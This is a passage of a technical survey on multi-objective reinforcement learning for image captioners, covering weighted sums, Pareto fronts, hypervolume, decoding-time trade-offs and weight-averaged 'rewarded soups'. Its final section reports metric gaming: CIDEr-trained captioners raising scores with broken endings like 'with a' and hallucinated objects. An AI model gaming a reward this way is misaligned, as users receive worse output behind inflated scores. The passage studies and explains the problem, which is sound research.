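| 5 | 70 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

Each model requires a full reinforcement learning run, and the developer has to store every captioner that might be needed. This is practical with two metrics, but not with a fine grid over the five usual ones.

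A coarse grid can miss useful compromises because even steps in the weights don't produce even steps in the scores. In the invented table from the first section, captioner A has the highest weighted sum when METEOR's weight is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and D when it is above 0.8. If these were the only captioners that training could reach, a sweep in steps of 0.1 would produce A at least five times. A user who raised METEOR's weight from 0.1 to 0.4 would still need A, but raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 would mean switching to B.

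Pirotta, Parisi and Restelli (2014), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Pareto Frontier Approximation Supplementary Material*, train a function that maps a setting $t$ to the parameters of a policy, so a single run produces a whole curve of trade-offs without separate runs. But they tested it on small control problems, where the function had only a few parameters, whereas a captioner has millions.

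### What a weighted sum misses

Even an infinitely fine grid can miss part of the front. Suppose training can reach three captioners, with scores of (10, 2) for X, (2, 10) for Y and (5, 5) for Z. None dominates another, so all three are on the front. With weight $w$ on the first metric and $1-w$ on the second, their weighted sums are

$$\text{X: } 2+8w, \qquad \text{Y: } 10-8w, \qquad \text{Z: } 5.$$

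The sums for X and Y always add up to 12, so one of them is at least 6. Z never has the highest sum, whatever the weights.

On a graph of the two scores, Z lies below the straight line from X to Y. Weighted sums can select only captioners on the outer edge of the set, which *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls the convex hull. The survey's example is a company that mines two minerals. One site has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and a third has some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, but no pair of prices makes it the most valuable.

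A defender of weighted sums can reply that Z is unnecessary. If the developer keeps both X and Y and picks one at random for each image, with equal probability, the average scores are (6, 6), which beat Z on both metrics. Changing the probabilities gives any other point on the line between X and Y. Reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so by that standard the equal mix is a better captioner than Z, and mixtures of X and Y fill the gap in the front.

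However, a person who reads one caption gets either (10, 2) or (2, 10). If a caption needs at least 4 on both metrics to be useful, Z always produces a useful caption and the coin toss never does. Hayes and colleagues make the same distinction for a daily traveler, who may want to balance cost and comfort over many trips or within every trip, and they note that the two aims need different methods. The coin toss also has to happen when the captioner is in use, because a single network that learns to imitate both X and Y will write the same caption for an image every time under greedy decoding.

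The argument also assumes that a model's score is the average of its captions' scores. That holds for CIDEr and CLIPScore but not for BLEU, which pools word counts over the whole test set. In the two-image example from the second section, pooling put the score far above the average of the two captions' scores, but it can also put it below. Suppose each reference has eight words. One captioner writes eight-word captions in which every word matches, and another writes 24-word captions in which six words match. Their BLEU-1 scores are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.63, but an equal mixture of the two scores 14/32, or 0.44.

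### Comparing fronts by hypervolume

Hypervolume sums up a whole front in one number. With two metrics, each captioner covers the rectangle between its own scores and a reference point, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. With three metrics it is a volume. Jafari, Mekala and colleagues (2024), in *MORL-Prompt*, write it as

$$H(S) = \Lambda\big(\{q : p_{\text{ref}} \le q \le p \text{ for some } p \in S\}\big),$$

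where $S$ is the set of scores, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference point, $\Lambda$ measures area or volume, and $\le$ has to hold for every metric.

With (0, 0) as the reference point, X and Y each cover an area of 20 and overlap in a square of area 4, so their hypervolume is 36. Z covers 25, of which X and Y already cover 16, so adding it raises the total to 45. Unlike a weighted sum, hypervolume increases when Z fills the gap between X and Y.

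Rame and colleagues instead measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower is better. With (10, 10) as the ideal point, X and Y leave an area of 64, and adding Z reduces it to 55. A reader has to check which convention a paper uses before deciding which of two fronts is better.

The comparison also depends on the reference point. If that point moves from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the two specialists, X and Y, cover nothing and Z covers 9. Units don't affect the comparison when the reference point is zero, because multiplying CIDEr by 100 multiplies every hypervolume by 100.

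Very different fronts can have the same hypervolume. A single captioner at (6, 6) has a hypervolume of 36, the same as X and Y together, but it offers the user no choice.

Pirotta and colleagues found that the reference point can also distort training when the objective is to improve the front itself. In one version of their objective, rewarding closeness to an ideal point collapsed the whole curve to a single balanced solution. Rewarding distance from a bad point instead produced a wide curve of dominated solutions that moved away from the true front.

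### Accuracy against diversity

Developers can also trace a front by varying the weight of a reward relative to the cross-entropy loss. In *Describing like Humans*, Wang and Chan (2019) studied the trade-off between accurate captions and varied ones. They trained the simple captioner and an attention captioner, both from Rennie and colleagues, on cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the CIDEr reward, with $\lambda$ set to 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20. They then sampled ten captions from each trained model for each of the 5,000 Karpathy test images.

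Accuracy was the average CIDEr of the ten captions. For diversity, Wang and Chan computed the CIDEr similarity between every pair of captions for an image and arranged the values in an $m \times m$ matrix, where $m$ is the number of captions. From its eigenvalues $e_1 \ge e_2 \ge \dots \ge e_m$, they computed

$$\text{Self-CIDEr} = -\log_m \frac{\sqrt{e_1}}{\sum_i \sqrt{e_i}}.$$

The eigenvalues show how many separate themes the captions contain. The score ranges from 0, when all the captions are identical and only $e_1$ is above zero, to 1, when they share nothing and the eigenvalues are equal. Two captions with a similarity of 0.5 have eigenvalues of 1.5 and 0.5, which give a score of 0.66. Workers rated the diversity of nine sets of captions for each of 100 images, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.62 with this score.

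Raising $\lambda$ increased accuracy and reduced diversity. This is expected, because a captioner maximizes its average CIDEr by always writing the highest-scoring caption, while cross-entropy trains it to spread its probability over all the references. Wang and Chan considered $\lambda = 5$ a good balance because it came closer to human captions on accuracy and diversity together.

Luo and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Analysis of diversity-accuracy tradeoff in image captioning*, showed that a developer can make this trade without retraining, by changing the sampling temperature $T$. The captioner divides the raw score of each word by $T$ before converting the scores into probabilities. If "dog" has a probability of 0.6 and "brown" has 0.4 at $T = 1$, "dog" rises to 0.69 at $T = 0.5$ and falls to 0.55 at $T = 2$. These are some of their results for a captioner without attention that they trained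 only with cross-entropy:

| Setting | METEOR | SPICE | Distinct word pairs per word | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0.33$ | 0.266 | 0.187 | 0.44 | 1,219 |
| $T = 0.5$ | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.55 | 1,683 |
| $T = 0.8$ | 0.240 | 0.166 | 0.71 | 3,206 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.214 | 0.144 | 0.81 | 4,875 |
| Adversarial training | 0.236 | 0.166 | 0.55 | 2,671 |

METEOR and SPICE score the most probable of five sampled captions. The last row is an earlier captioner trained adversarially, with a second network that evaluates the captions, to get more variety. The ordinary captioner at $T = 0.8$ dominates it, with the same SPICE and better values in the other columns.

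Luo and Shakhnarovich also varied the temperature of CIDEr-trained captioners, which had a worse trade-off between accuracy and diversity than captioners trained with cross-entropy in all their settings. CIDEr training may still be the better choice when a developer needs only one caption per image. But a sweep over $\lambda$ that samples only at $T = 1$ can make a compromise seem to require training another model when changing the temperature of an existing one would achieve it.

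### CIDEr against CLIPScore

Temperature changes how varied the captions are, while a method called classifier-free guidance changes how specific they are. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, used it to trade CIDEr for CLIPScore. They fine-tuned a captioner on COCO with cross-entropy and hid the image in half of the training examples, so the network also learned which captions are common in general. At each word, the program runs the network with and without the image and combines the two raw scores:

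$$f_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(f_{\text{with}} - f_{\text{without}}).$$

With $\gamma = 1$, this is ordinary decoding. A larger $\gamma$ favors words that the image makes much more likely. Suppose "dog" has a raw score of 5 without the image and 8 with it, while "dachshund" has 1 and 7. With $\gamma = 1$, the captioner writes "dog", because 8 is higher than 7. With $\gamma = 2$, the scores are 11 and 13, so it writes "dachshund".

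Kornblith and colleagues decoded one trained model greedily at six settings. In this table, recall is the share of captions for which CLIP picks out the right image from the test set:

| $\gamma$ | CIDEr | CLIPScore | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 126.1 | 0.775 | 26.5% |
| 1.2 | 124.1 | 0.785 | 31.3% |
| 1.5 | 113.2 | 0.796 | 36.6% |
| 2.0 | 78.6 | 0.808 | 44.6% |
| 3.0 | 41.7 | 0.808 | 49.4% |
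| 4.0 | 17.3 | 0.782 | 44.7% |

The setting of 4.0 is worse than 3.0 on all three measures, so it is not on the front. The other settings are on it, although 2.0 also beats 3.0 if only CIDEr and CLIPScore are counted, at least to three decimals. Going from 1.0 to 1.2 raises recall by 4.8 points and lowers CIDEr by 2, while going from 2.0 to 3.0 raises recall by the same amount and lowers CIDEr by 37. Each further point of recall lowers CIDEr by more than the one before, so there is no gap like the one around Z, and every setting from 1.0 to 3.0 is the best choice under some weighted sum of CIDEr and recall.

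Some of the extra detail is accurate. On photographs of 120 dog breeds, the share of captions that named a breed rose from 1.9 percent without guidance to 42.4 percent at $\gamma = 2$, while the share of those names that were correct fell only from 61.7 to 58.5 percent. CIDEr drops because the people who wrote COCO's captions usually wrote "dog" rather than the breed. At $\gamma = 3$, however, the captions contain repeated words and nonsense like "misshappi", which neither CLIPScore nor recall reflects.

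Raters saw little difference between unguided captions ($\gamma = 1$) and guided ones ($\gamma = 2$), although guidance lowered CIDEr by 38 percent. When they judged in a single survey which caption was "better" and which was "more descriptive", they chose the unguided captions as better slightly more often (50.5 against 46.6 percent) and the guided ones as more descriptive slightly more often (52.7 against 45.8 percent). When they answered the two questions in separate surveys, neither difference was significant.

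Kornblith and colleagues moved the front further out with another decoding method, which combined the captioner with a language model prompted with ten descriptive captions. It reached a CIDEr of 114.4 and a recall of 39.6 percent, compared with 109.3 and 39.0 percent for classifier-free guidance at $\gamma = 1.6$. Tracing these fronts takes almost no compute once the model is trained, whereas adding CLIPScore to the reward would require a new training run for every weighting.

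### Training without a weighted sum

Some rewards can select Z. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes the Tchebycheff function, which depends only on the metric with the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score, apart from a tiny extra term. With an ideal of 10 on both metrics and weights of 0.5, the penalty is 4 for X and Y and 2.5 for Z. Multiplying the two scores also favors Z, which scores 25, while X and Y each score 20.

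The program has to apply such a reward to each caption before averaging, so that a coin toss between X and Y still earns 20. If it averaged the scores first, the coin toss would earn 6 × 6 = 36 and beat Z again.

Jafari and colleagues compared the average, the product and the hypervolume as rewards for training a small network that writes prompts for a language model. One task was to rewrite modern English in Shakespeare's style while keeping the content and sounding positive:

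| Reward | Content | Style | Positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 19.6 | 79.3 | 38.3 |
| Product | 34.6 | 57.8 | 35.1 |
| Hypervolume | 25.4 | 67.9 | 38.8 |

Training on the average produced strong style but poor content, while the product gave the most even result. None of the three dominates another, so the new rewards led to different compromises without improving on the old one. On a translation task the differences were small. The hypervolume reward here is the area covered by a set of sampled outputs, so one lucky output with high scores on everything can cover nearly the whole area and hide the poor quality of the rest.

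In *POCA*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) work with images that contain written text and use dominance to decide which samples GRPO learns from. They found that rewards conflicted for 50 of 100 training samples under ordinary GRPO. Within each group, their method treats images that no other image dominates as good examples and images that dominate no other image as bad ones. It gives the rest an advantage of zero.

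The same sorting would work on captions, since it needs only their scores. The second section had three dog captions: A ("a dog on the beach"), B ("a brown dog runs on the beach near some people") and C ("a brown dog runs on the beach"). With ROUGE-L and METEOR as the rewards, B and C are the good examples and A is the bad one. With BLEU-1 and METEOR, B falls into both sets because it neither dominates another caption nor is dominated by one. When metrics disagree about most captions, the sorting filters out very few, so the trade-off between the metrics still depends on the advantages.

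Fan and colleagues report gains in both text accuracy and image quality, but their system also orders the training prompts from easy to hard, which may explain part of the improvement.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, build a separate front for each prompt given to an image generator. They generate many images for the prompt, find the ones that no other image dominates, and train the generator to move its dominated images toward them. They argue that a single target for all prompts is harmful because some prompts allow much higher rewards than others, and a generator trained toward a score it can't reach will exploit flaws in the reward.

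With two rewards, 48 percent of images beat the original model's on every reward. With four, 17 percent did. If training had no effect and the rewards were unrelated, these shares would be about 25 and 6 percent. The method therefore helps, but most images still did not improve on every reward. Human raters preferred the method's images in nearly 80 percent of comparisons.

None of these three experiments trained a captioner. Ba and colleagues' method would also need changes to work for captions, because it sends gradients from the reward model back through the generated image, and gradients can't pass directly through a caption's words.

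## Can averaging the weights of a few models replace many training runs?

Trying every weighting of five metrics in steps of 0.1 takes 1,001 training runs. Rame and colleagues need only one run per metric. They train one captioner on BLEU-1, another on ROUGE and so on, then average the captioners' parameters to get compromises between the metrics. On COCO, averaging two captioners gave about as good a set of trade-offs between BLEU-1 and ROUGE as training on mixed rewards did. For BLEU-1 and METEOR, training on a mixed reward worked better than averaging.

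They call the result a rewarded soup, after an earlier method, model soups, which averages several models trained for the same objective. Researchers also call a network's parameters its weights, so this kind of averaging is known as "weight interpolation". These weights are different from the weights on the metrics in a mixed reward.

### The recipe

For $N$ metrics, the method has three steps:

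1. Take one trained captioner and fine-tune $N$ copies of it with reinforcement learning, each on a different metric. This gives the parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$.
2. Choose mixing coefficients $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_N$ that are zero or more and add up to 1, and compute $\theta_\lambda = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$. Try many sets of coefficients on validation images and keep the set that best serves the user.
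3. Caption new images with the averaged network.

If a parameter is 0.30 in the BLEU-1 model and 0.50 in the ROUGE model, it becomes 0.40 in an equal average. The averaged network is as large and as fast as each of the originals. The developer can choose the compromise after training, because step 2 only requires captioning some validation images. This still takes some compute, since there are as many sets of coefficients to try as there are weightings in a sweep, but captioning 5,000 images takes far less than a training run. Adding another metric later requires only one more run.

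Rame and colleagues base the method on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity, which in their version means that for every metric $k$ and every choice of coefficients,

$$R_k\Big(\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i\Big) \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i R_k(\theta_i).$$

Under the hypothesis, the averaged model scores at least as high on each reward as the average of the original models' scores. For captioners X and Y from the previous section, with scores of (10, 2) and (2, 10), averaging the parameters equally would give a model that scores at least (6, 6). That matches the average score from choosing between X and Y by coin toss, and the developer would need only one network. But the hypothesis concerns a model's overall scores, so some of the averaged model's captions could still be as lopsided as those of X or Y.

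The second hypothesis is that the set of all averages,

$$\Big\{\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i \ :\ \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i \lambda_i = 1\Big\},$$

is a Pareto coverage set, which means that for every point on the front it contains a model with those scores. If so, and if the user's own reward is a weighted sum of the metrics, one of the averages is the best possible model for that user, since the best model for a weighted sum is on the front.

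### Why an average of two networks can work

Averaging the weights of working captioners doesn't necessarily produce another working captioner. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$ returns the input unchanged when $(a, b)$ is either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, -1)$. The average of those two settings is $(0, 0)$, which returns zero for every input. Large networks have a similar problem, because two of them can do the same job with their internal units in a different order.

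The situation changes if both networks start from the same place. Suppose one copy of $(1, 1)$ moves to $(1.2, 1)$ during fine-tuning and another moves to $(1, 1.2)$. Both now multiply their input by 1.2, and their average, $(1.1, 1.1)$, multiplies it by 1.21. If they move twice as far, to $(1.4, 1)$ and $(1, 1.4)$, the average multiplies by 1.44 instead of 1.4. The error is four times as large, 0.04 instead of 0.01. Rame and colleagues give the general version. If $f(x, \theta)$ is the network's prediction for input $x$, then

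$$f(x, \theta_\lambda) = (1-\lambda) f(x, \theta_1) + \lambda f(x, \theta_2) + O\big(\lVert\theta_1 - \theta_2\rVert^2\big).$$

Averaging the models' weights therefore gives nearly the same predictions as averaging their predictions, with an error that grows with the square of the distance between their weights.

*Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) reports that researchers first found curved paths between separately trained networks along which the loss stays roughly constant, and then straight ones between small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Frankle and colleagues, in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), found that such straight paths also connect large vision networks that share the first epochs of training (an epoch is one pass through the data). *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) credits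 them with the term "linear mode connectivity".

That work used a single measure, such as accuracy, and all the networks had the same goal. A rewarded soup is a harder test because each run optimizes a different reward, which may make its model diverge from the others. Rame and colleagues note that linear connectivity does not hold for networks trained from scratch, that reordering the units to restore it has had only moderate success, and that other researchers have found that it can fail in text classification.

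### The front between BLEU-1 and ROUGE

For captioning, Rame and colleagues started from ExpansionNet v2, whose visual encoder (the part that turns the image into numbers) is a Swin Transformer. ExpansionNet v2 was among the best captioners of its time, and its developers had already trained it on COCO, first with cross-entropy and then to optimize CIDEr. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned copies of it for six epochs with self-critical training, using BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE or METEOR as the reward. They used the developers' code and settings, but cut the batch size from 24 to 18 images to fit their hardware and adapted the learning rate. Most runs kept the visual encoder frozen. The captioning experiments took 1,500 GPU hours in total.

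Training on BLEU-1 alone lowered ROUGE and BLEU-4 somewhat. Averaging the weights of the BLEU-1 and ROUGE models gave scores on a curve above the straight line between the two models' scores, as the first hypothesis predicts. The curve had about the same shape as the front from training models on different weighted sums of the two metrics, and both had a hypervolume of 0.140 (lower is better here).

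The trade-off was small. In a graph from Rame and colleagues that shows the starting model and the fine-tuned ones, the scale runs only from 0.825 to 0.850 for BLEU-1 and from 0.603 to 0.611 for ROUGE. So a user who picks the wrong end of the front loses at most about 2.5 points of BLEU-1 or 0.8 points of ROUGE. The models probably stayed this close because they all started from the same strong captioner and trained for only six more epochs, which is also when averaging should work best.

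The results for other pairs of metrics fit this explanation. The spreads below are rough, since they come from the scales of the graphs:

| Metrics | Spread of scores, in points | Averaging compared with a mixed reward |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 and ROUGE | 0.7 and 0.4 | Better |
| BLEU-1 and ROUGE | 2.5 and 0.8 | About equal |
| BLEU-1 and METEOR | 7 and 1.2 | Worse |

Rame and colleagues conclude that averaging weights beats training on a mixed reward by the most when the rewards are similar. METEOR was the outlier among their metrics because training on it lowered the others, as Rennie and colleagues had also found. In the first row, averaging wins by at most a few tenths of a point, so part of the difference could be luck. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging may also cancel some of the random variation between runs, which would explain how it can beat a mixed reward.

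### Choosing the coefficients

A user who wants to give ROUGE a weight of 0.3 still has to choose the mixing coefficient $\lambda$. For BLEU-1 and ROUGE, setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 as well was close to optimal, and so was choosing it by testing several values on other images. In general, though, the best $\lambda$ can differ from the user's weight. Suppose each reward falls equally in every direction from its best model, but the second falls twice as fast as the first. For a user who weights the rewards equally, the formula in the paper then gives a coefficient of 2/3, which keeps the average closer to the second model because moving away from that model lowers its reward faster.

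As the ROUGE model's share increased, BLEU-1 fell along a straight line, while ROUGE rose along a curve. BLEU-2 was highest when the BLEU-1 model made up most of the average, which makes sense because both metrics reward matching words. On metrics that neither model had trained on, the averaged models often beat both original models. Rame and colleagues take this as evidence that averaging reduces reward misspecification.

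They also estimated how many runs a sweep needs to match two runs plus averaging. They imagined users whose weight on the second reward could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, gave each user the best of 11 averages, and compared this with the best of $M$ models from a sweep. The sweep needed many more than two models to match the averages. The comparison slightly understates how well a sweep can do, because it averages over all choices of $M$ weightings from a list of 11. Some of these choices are poor, such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a developer with three runs would probably spread the weightings out.

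### Five models in one

Rame and colleagues then averaged five models with equal coefficients, one for each of BLEU-1, BLEU-4, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr. They trained new models for the first four metrics and used the starting captioner for CIDEr, because it had already been trained on CIDEr and a second round of CIDEr training improved neither CIDEr nor the other metrics.

This soup beat the starting model on every metric except CIDEr, so a user who cares mainly about CIDEr is better off with the original. Some gains were expected after training on four new metrics. The useful result is that one network kept gains on all four, even though training on METEOR alone had made the other scores worse. Rame and colleagues also built soups with one, two, three and four models, and found that each additional model extended the improvement to more metrics.

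We don't know how close the five-metric soup comes to the front, because measuring that would require a compute-heavy sweep. The evidence is also incomplete because the CIDEr run failed, so CIDEr, the reward that helped the other metrics most in Rennie's experiments, appears only in the starting point. A soup might behave differently if its models started from a captioner trained only with cross-entropy and CIDEr were one of several new rewards, because the models' weights would have further to move.

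### Repeats and variations

To check that the result was not due to chance, Rame and colleagues trained a second BLEU-1 model and a second ROUGE model with different random seeds, which changed the order of the images and the random alterations to them. Across the four possible pairings of a BLEU-1 model with a ROUGE model, the averaged models' scores consistently lay above the straight line between the scores of the two models in each pair.

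The extra models also make it possible to average two models trained on the same reward, as an ordinary model soup does. Averaging the two BLEU-1 models mostly reduced random variation and covered only a small part of the front. Averaging a fine-tuned model with the starting model also covered only a small part. So most of the range comes from training on different rewards. The two kinds of averaging can be combined by first averaging the two models for each reward and then interpolating between the results.

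Averaging the models' weights still worked when training was doubled from 6 to 12 epochs, which might have pushed the models too far apart. It also worked when the whole network was trained, including the visual encoder.

In another test, Rame and colleagues varied the coefficient $\lambda$ from −0.5 to 1.5 instead of keeping it between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1.5$, for example, the parameters are $1.5\,\theta_{\text{ROUGE}} - 0.5\,\theta_{\text{BLEU-1}}$, which lies beyond the ROUGE model on the side away from the BLEU-1 model. The ROUGE axis on their graph now has to extend down to 0.590, compared with 0.603 before. They suggest that a negative coefficient can be used to lower a reward deliberately. This could be useful to a developer who has a model that does more of something unwanted and can subtract that model.

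### Where averaging falls short

Rame and colleagues provide the clearest evidence against the second hypothesis. They trained a captioner on an equal mixture of BLEU-1 and ROUGE, then averaged its weights with those of each of the two specialists in turn. This produced a better front than averaging the specialists directly, which shows that the direct averages had left room for improvement. As a compromise for developers who can do more training runs than they have metrics, they suggest training a few models on mixed rewards and then averaging between them.

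Averaging the predictions of the BLEU-1 and ROUGE models also did better than averaging their parameters. But it requires running both networks for every caption, which doubles the computation, so Rame and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair. The extra computation might be acceptable for captioning an archive once, but much less so for a service that captions millions of new images a day.

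Averaging had a larger failure in image generation. They fine-tuned a text-to-image model on two reward models for aesthetic quality, one trained on 250,000 images from a photography dataset and the other on 3,500 real-life and manga images. With these two rewards, averaging weights gave a better front than training on the mixed reward. Then they added a third reward, the estimated probability that an image is free of unsafe content. It conflicted with the other two because the detector flagged low-quality images less often. With all three rewards, the model trained on the mixed reward beat the average of the three specialists.

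Rame and colleagues suspect that opposed rewards drive the models too far apart for averaging. They propose first training a model on the mixture of all three rewards, then training each specialist from that model, and then averaging the specialists. The result also qualifies their claim about the longer captioning runs that a shared starting model is the only condition for linear connectivity. A shared starting model may be enough for BLEU-1 and ROUGE, but it apparently wasn't enough for the image generators, which also had one.

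Weight averaging gave mixed results on some of their other tasks. For finding the object that a phrase refers to, they trained separate models for small, medium and large objects. Averaging the three only recovered the starting model's accuracy across sizes, though training on the mixed reward did no better. They also trained a simulated robot to walk, using one reward for speed alone and another that also penalized strong movements. There, training on a mix of the two rewards slightly beat averaging the weights.

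### How much can an average lose?

For two rewards, Rame and colleagues derive a limit on the loss in a simplified setting. They assume that each reward falls off quadratically from its own best model:

$$R_i(\theta) = R_i(\theta_i) - \sum_j \eta_i^j\,(\theta^j - \theta_i^j)^2.$$

Here $\theta^j$ is the $j$-th parameter, and the curvature $\eta_i^j > 0$ determines how fast reward $i$ drops when that parameter moves away from its best value.

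A network with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, shows where the loss comes from. Suppose the specialist for the first reward is at $(0, 0)$, the specialist for the second is at $(1, 1)$, and

$$R_1 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}y^2, \qquad R_2 = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(1-x)^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1-y)^2.$$

Each specialist scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. Their equal average, $(0.5, 0.5)$, scores 0.75 on both, compared with the 0.5 expected from picking a specialist at random. But the point $(1/3, 2/3)$ dominates the average, scoring 0.778 on both. The first reward is more sensitive to $x$ and the second to $y$, so the best compromise keeps $x$ closer to the first specialist and $y$ closer to the second. A soup can't reach this point because it uses the same coefficient for every parameter.

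Now let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two rewards' curvatures for any one parameter, which is 2 in the example. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the specialists, meaning how much the score on a reward drops if the user switches from its own specialist to the other one, and suppose this gap is the same for both rewards. For a user who gives the second reward a weight of $\mu$ and the first $1-\mu$, the best average falls short of the best possible model by at most

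$$\frac{\mu^2(1-\mu)^2(M-1)^2}{\mu(1-\mu)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta.$$

With equal weights, $\mu = 1/2$, the numerator is $(M-1)^2/16$ and the denominator is $(M-1)^2/4 + M = (M+1)^2/4$. The limit becomes

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\right)^2\Delta.$$

These are the values when the specialists score 1 and 0, as in the example, so that $\Delta = 1$:

| Largest curvature ratio $M$ | Score of the equal average | Largest possible loss | Highest possible score |
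|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.028 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.167 | 0.917 |
| No limit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

The proof works like the example. Each parameter has its own best mixing coefficient, and the loss equals the gap times the variance of these coefficients, with parameters that matter more counting more toward the variance. For equal weights and $M = 2$, the coefficients all lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and average 1/2. Their variance is largest when half of the influence is at each end of this range, which gives $(1/6)^2 = 0.028$. For $M = 10$, the coefficients lie between 1/11 and 10/11, so the largest variance is $(9/22)^2 = 0.167$.

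The result depends on strong assumptions. A quadratic is a reasonable approximation only while the models stay close together. The formula assumes that the effect of changing one parameter does not depend on the others, or at least that a single change of coordinates makes this true for both rewards. It also assumes that each specialist has reached the maximum of its own reward. This last assumption failed in the image-generation experiment, where mixing 10 or 20 percent of one aesthetic specialist into the other raised both rewards, including the one the second specialist was trained on.

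$M$ is also the largest ratio over all the parameters, and a captioner has millions, so it could be far above 10. Without a limit on $M$, the loss in the table could reach 0.25, the whole distance from 0.75 to a perfect score. The bound is more useful as an explanation of why averaging suits similar rewards, which have similar curvatures, than as a guarantee. Still, a quarter of a small gap is not much. For the BLEU-1 and ROUGE captioners, it would be about 0.2 ROUGE points.

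Giving each parameter its own coefficient would remove this source of loss. Rame and colleagues cite an existing method that sets these coefficients by estimating the curvatures, but note that this is difficult for networks with billions of parameters.

### Later methods

*Bone Soups* (2025) trains its models on combinations of the rewards before merging them. This is similar to adding a mixed-reward captioner, which also improved results. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward for faithfulness to the post and another for human preference, the method clearly beat both rewarded soups and MOD, which combines the models' predictions as they generate text. It had a lower hypervolume than RiC, which trains a single model to follow the preferences stated in its prompt. However, RiC followed changes in the preferences poorly and produced only six points on the front.

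A model like RiC's takes the user's preferences as input, so it needs no averaging, but a new objective may require retraining it. *Personalized Soups* compared parameter merging with a model of this type on language-model preferences, where users write new preferences of their own. Merging performed competitively and required much less training, since adding a preference did not require retraining the underlying model.

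*Pareto Merging* (2024) learns a set of merged models for users to choose from. One experiment merged eight image classifiers and compared the resulting models by accuracy on eight objectives. When the method built on a strong existing merging method, most of the 30 models sampled from the set dominated those from the baselines. With two simpler base methods, the paper reports only that the base model did not dominate any of the sampled models. This is weak evidence because, with eight objectives, the chance that a particular model dominates another would be 1 in 256 if the two were equally good overall and their scores were unrelated.

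*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* instead reduces the compute needed for each run. It trains language models directly on human preference data for a given weighting of the objectives, without reinforcement learning. The paper reports a front at least as good as the usual reinforcement learning approach produces, with a third of the compute. The number of runs still grows with the number of weightings.

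None of these comparisons involved captions, so the COCO experiments remain the main evidence on whether averaging works for captioners. Recent captioning systems often fix one mixture of rewards before training. *MECap-R1* (2025), which generates descriptions of emotion, trains on a weighted sum of an emotion reward, BLEU and SPICE. *VCap* scores each image caption from 0 to 10 on correctness, completeness and text quality, and gives these scores fixed weights of 0.05, 0.04 and 0.01. It justifies the low weight on text quality by reporting that removing that score lowered the average on a caption benchmark by only 0.14.

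By training three specialist models, each on one reward, instead of one model on a mixture of rewards, a developer could adjust the balance between rewards after training. But a specialist trained only on text quality would get little reward for describing the image, and it might drift too far from the other two for the average to work.

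## How do captioners raise a metric without writing better captions?

Mixing rewards or averaging models can balance several metrics, but this only helps if higher scores come from better captions. Chen and colleagues use "gaming" to describe a sentence that scores highly on an automatic metric but that people judge to be poor. The SPICE-trained captioner that kept adding buses and streets was an early case. Captioners trained on CIDEr also produced such sentences. Many of their captions broke off mid-phrase, fitted thousands of other pictures or mentioned objects that weren't there.

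### Captions that end in "with a"

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) examined captions from a model whose self-critical training used CIDEr as the reward. On COCO validation images, 46.4 percent of the captions ended in fragments like "with a", "on a" or "of a". One of them, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", had a CIDEr score of 160.1, above the model's average of 101.8.

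Word-overlap metrics reward matching phrases even when the sentence is incomplete. For example, caption C from the earlier sections is "a brown dog runs on the beach", and one of its references continues with "near the water". Adding only "near the" to C raises its ROUGE-L from 0.894 to 0.938 and its METEOR from 0.793 to 0.908. The fragment "with a" is so common in captions that it probably matches something in most sets of references. When Guo and colleagues cut such fragments off the model's captions, its CIDEr fell from 101.8 to 96.1.

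The standard version of self-critical training avoids broken endings by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word when it computes the reward. "Water" followed by the marker then matches the end of the reference, while "the" followed by the marker matches nothing. CIDEr also gives these pairs more weight than a common word like "a", so a broken ending lowers the score.

Rennie and colleagues had mentioned the marker's role in 2016, but they gave only a few examples and no measurements. Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, who are not the group behind *CorrGRPO*, trained the same captioner with and without the marker from four random starting points. These are the average results on the Karpathy test images:

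| | CIDEr | Broken endings |
|---|---|---|
| Marker included | 128.9 | None |
| Marker left out | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| Marker left out, fragments removed afterwards | 127.3 | None |

Leaving out the marker raised CIDEr by 2.0 points on average, and by up to 4.3 points in one run on the validation images. With the fragments removed, the same captions scored lower than those from standard training, so the omission did not improve the rest of the sentence. Leaving out the marker probably also caused the fragments in Guo's experiment, where nearly the same share of captions broke off.

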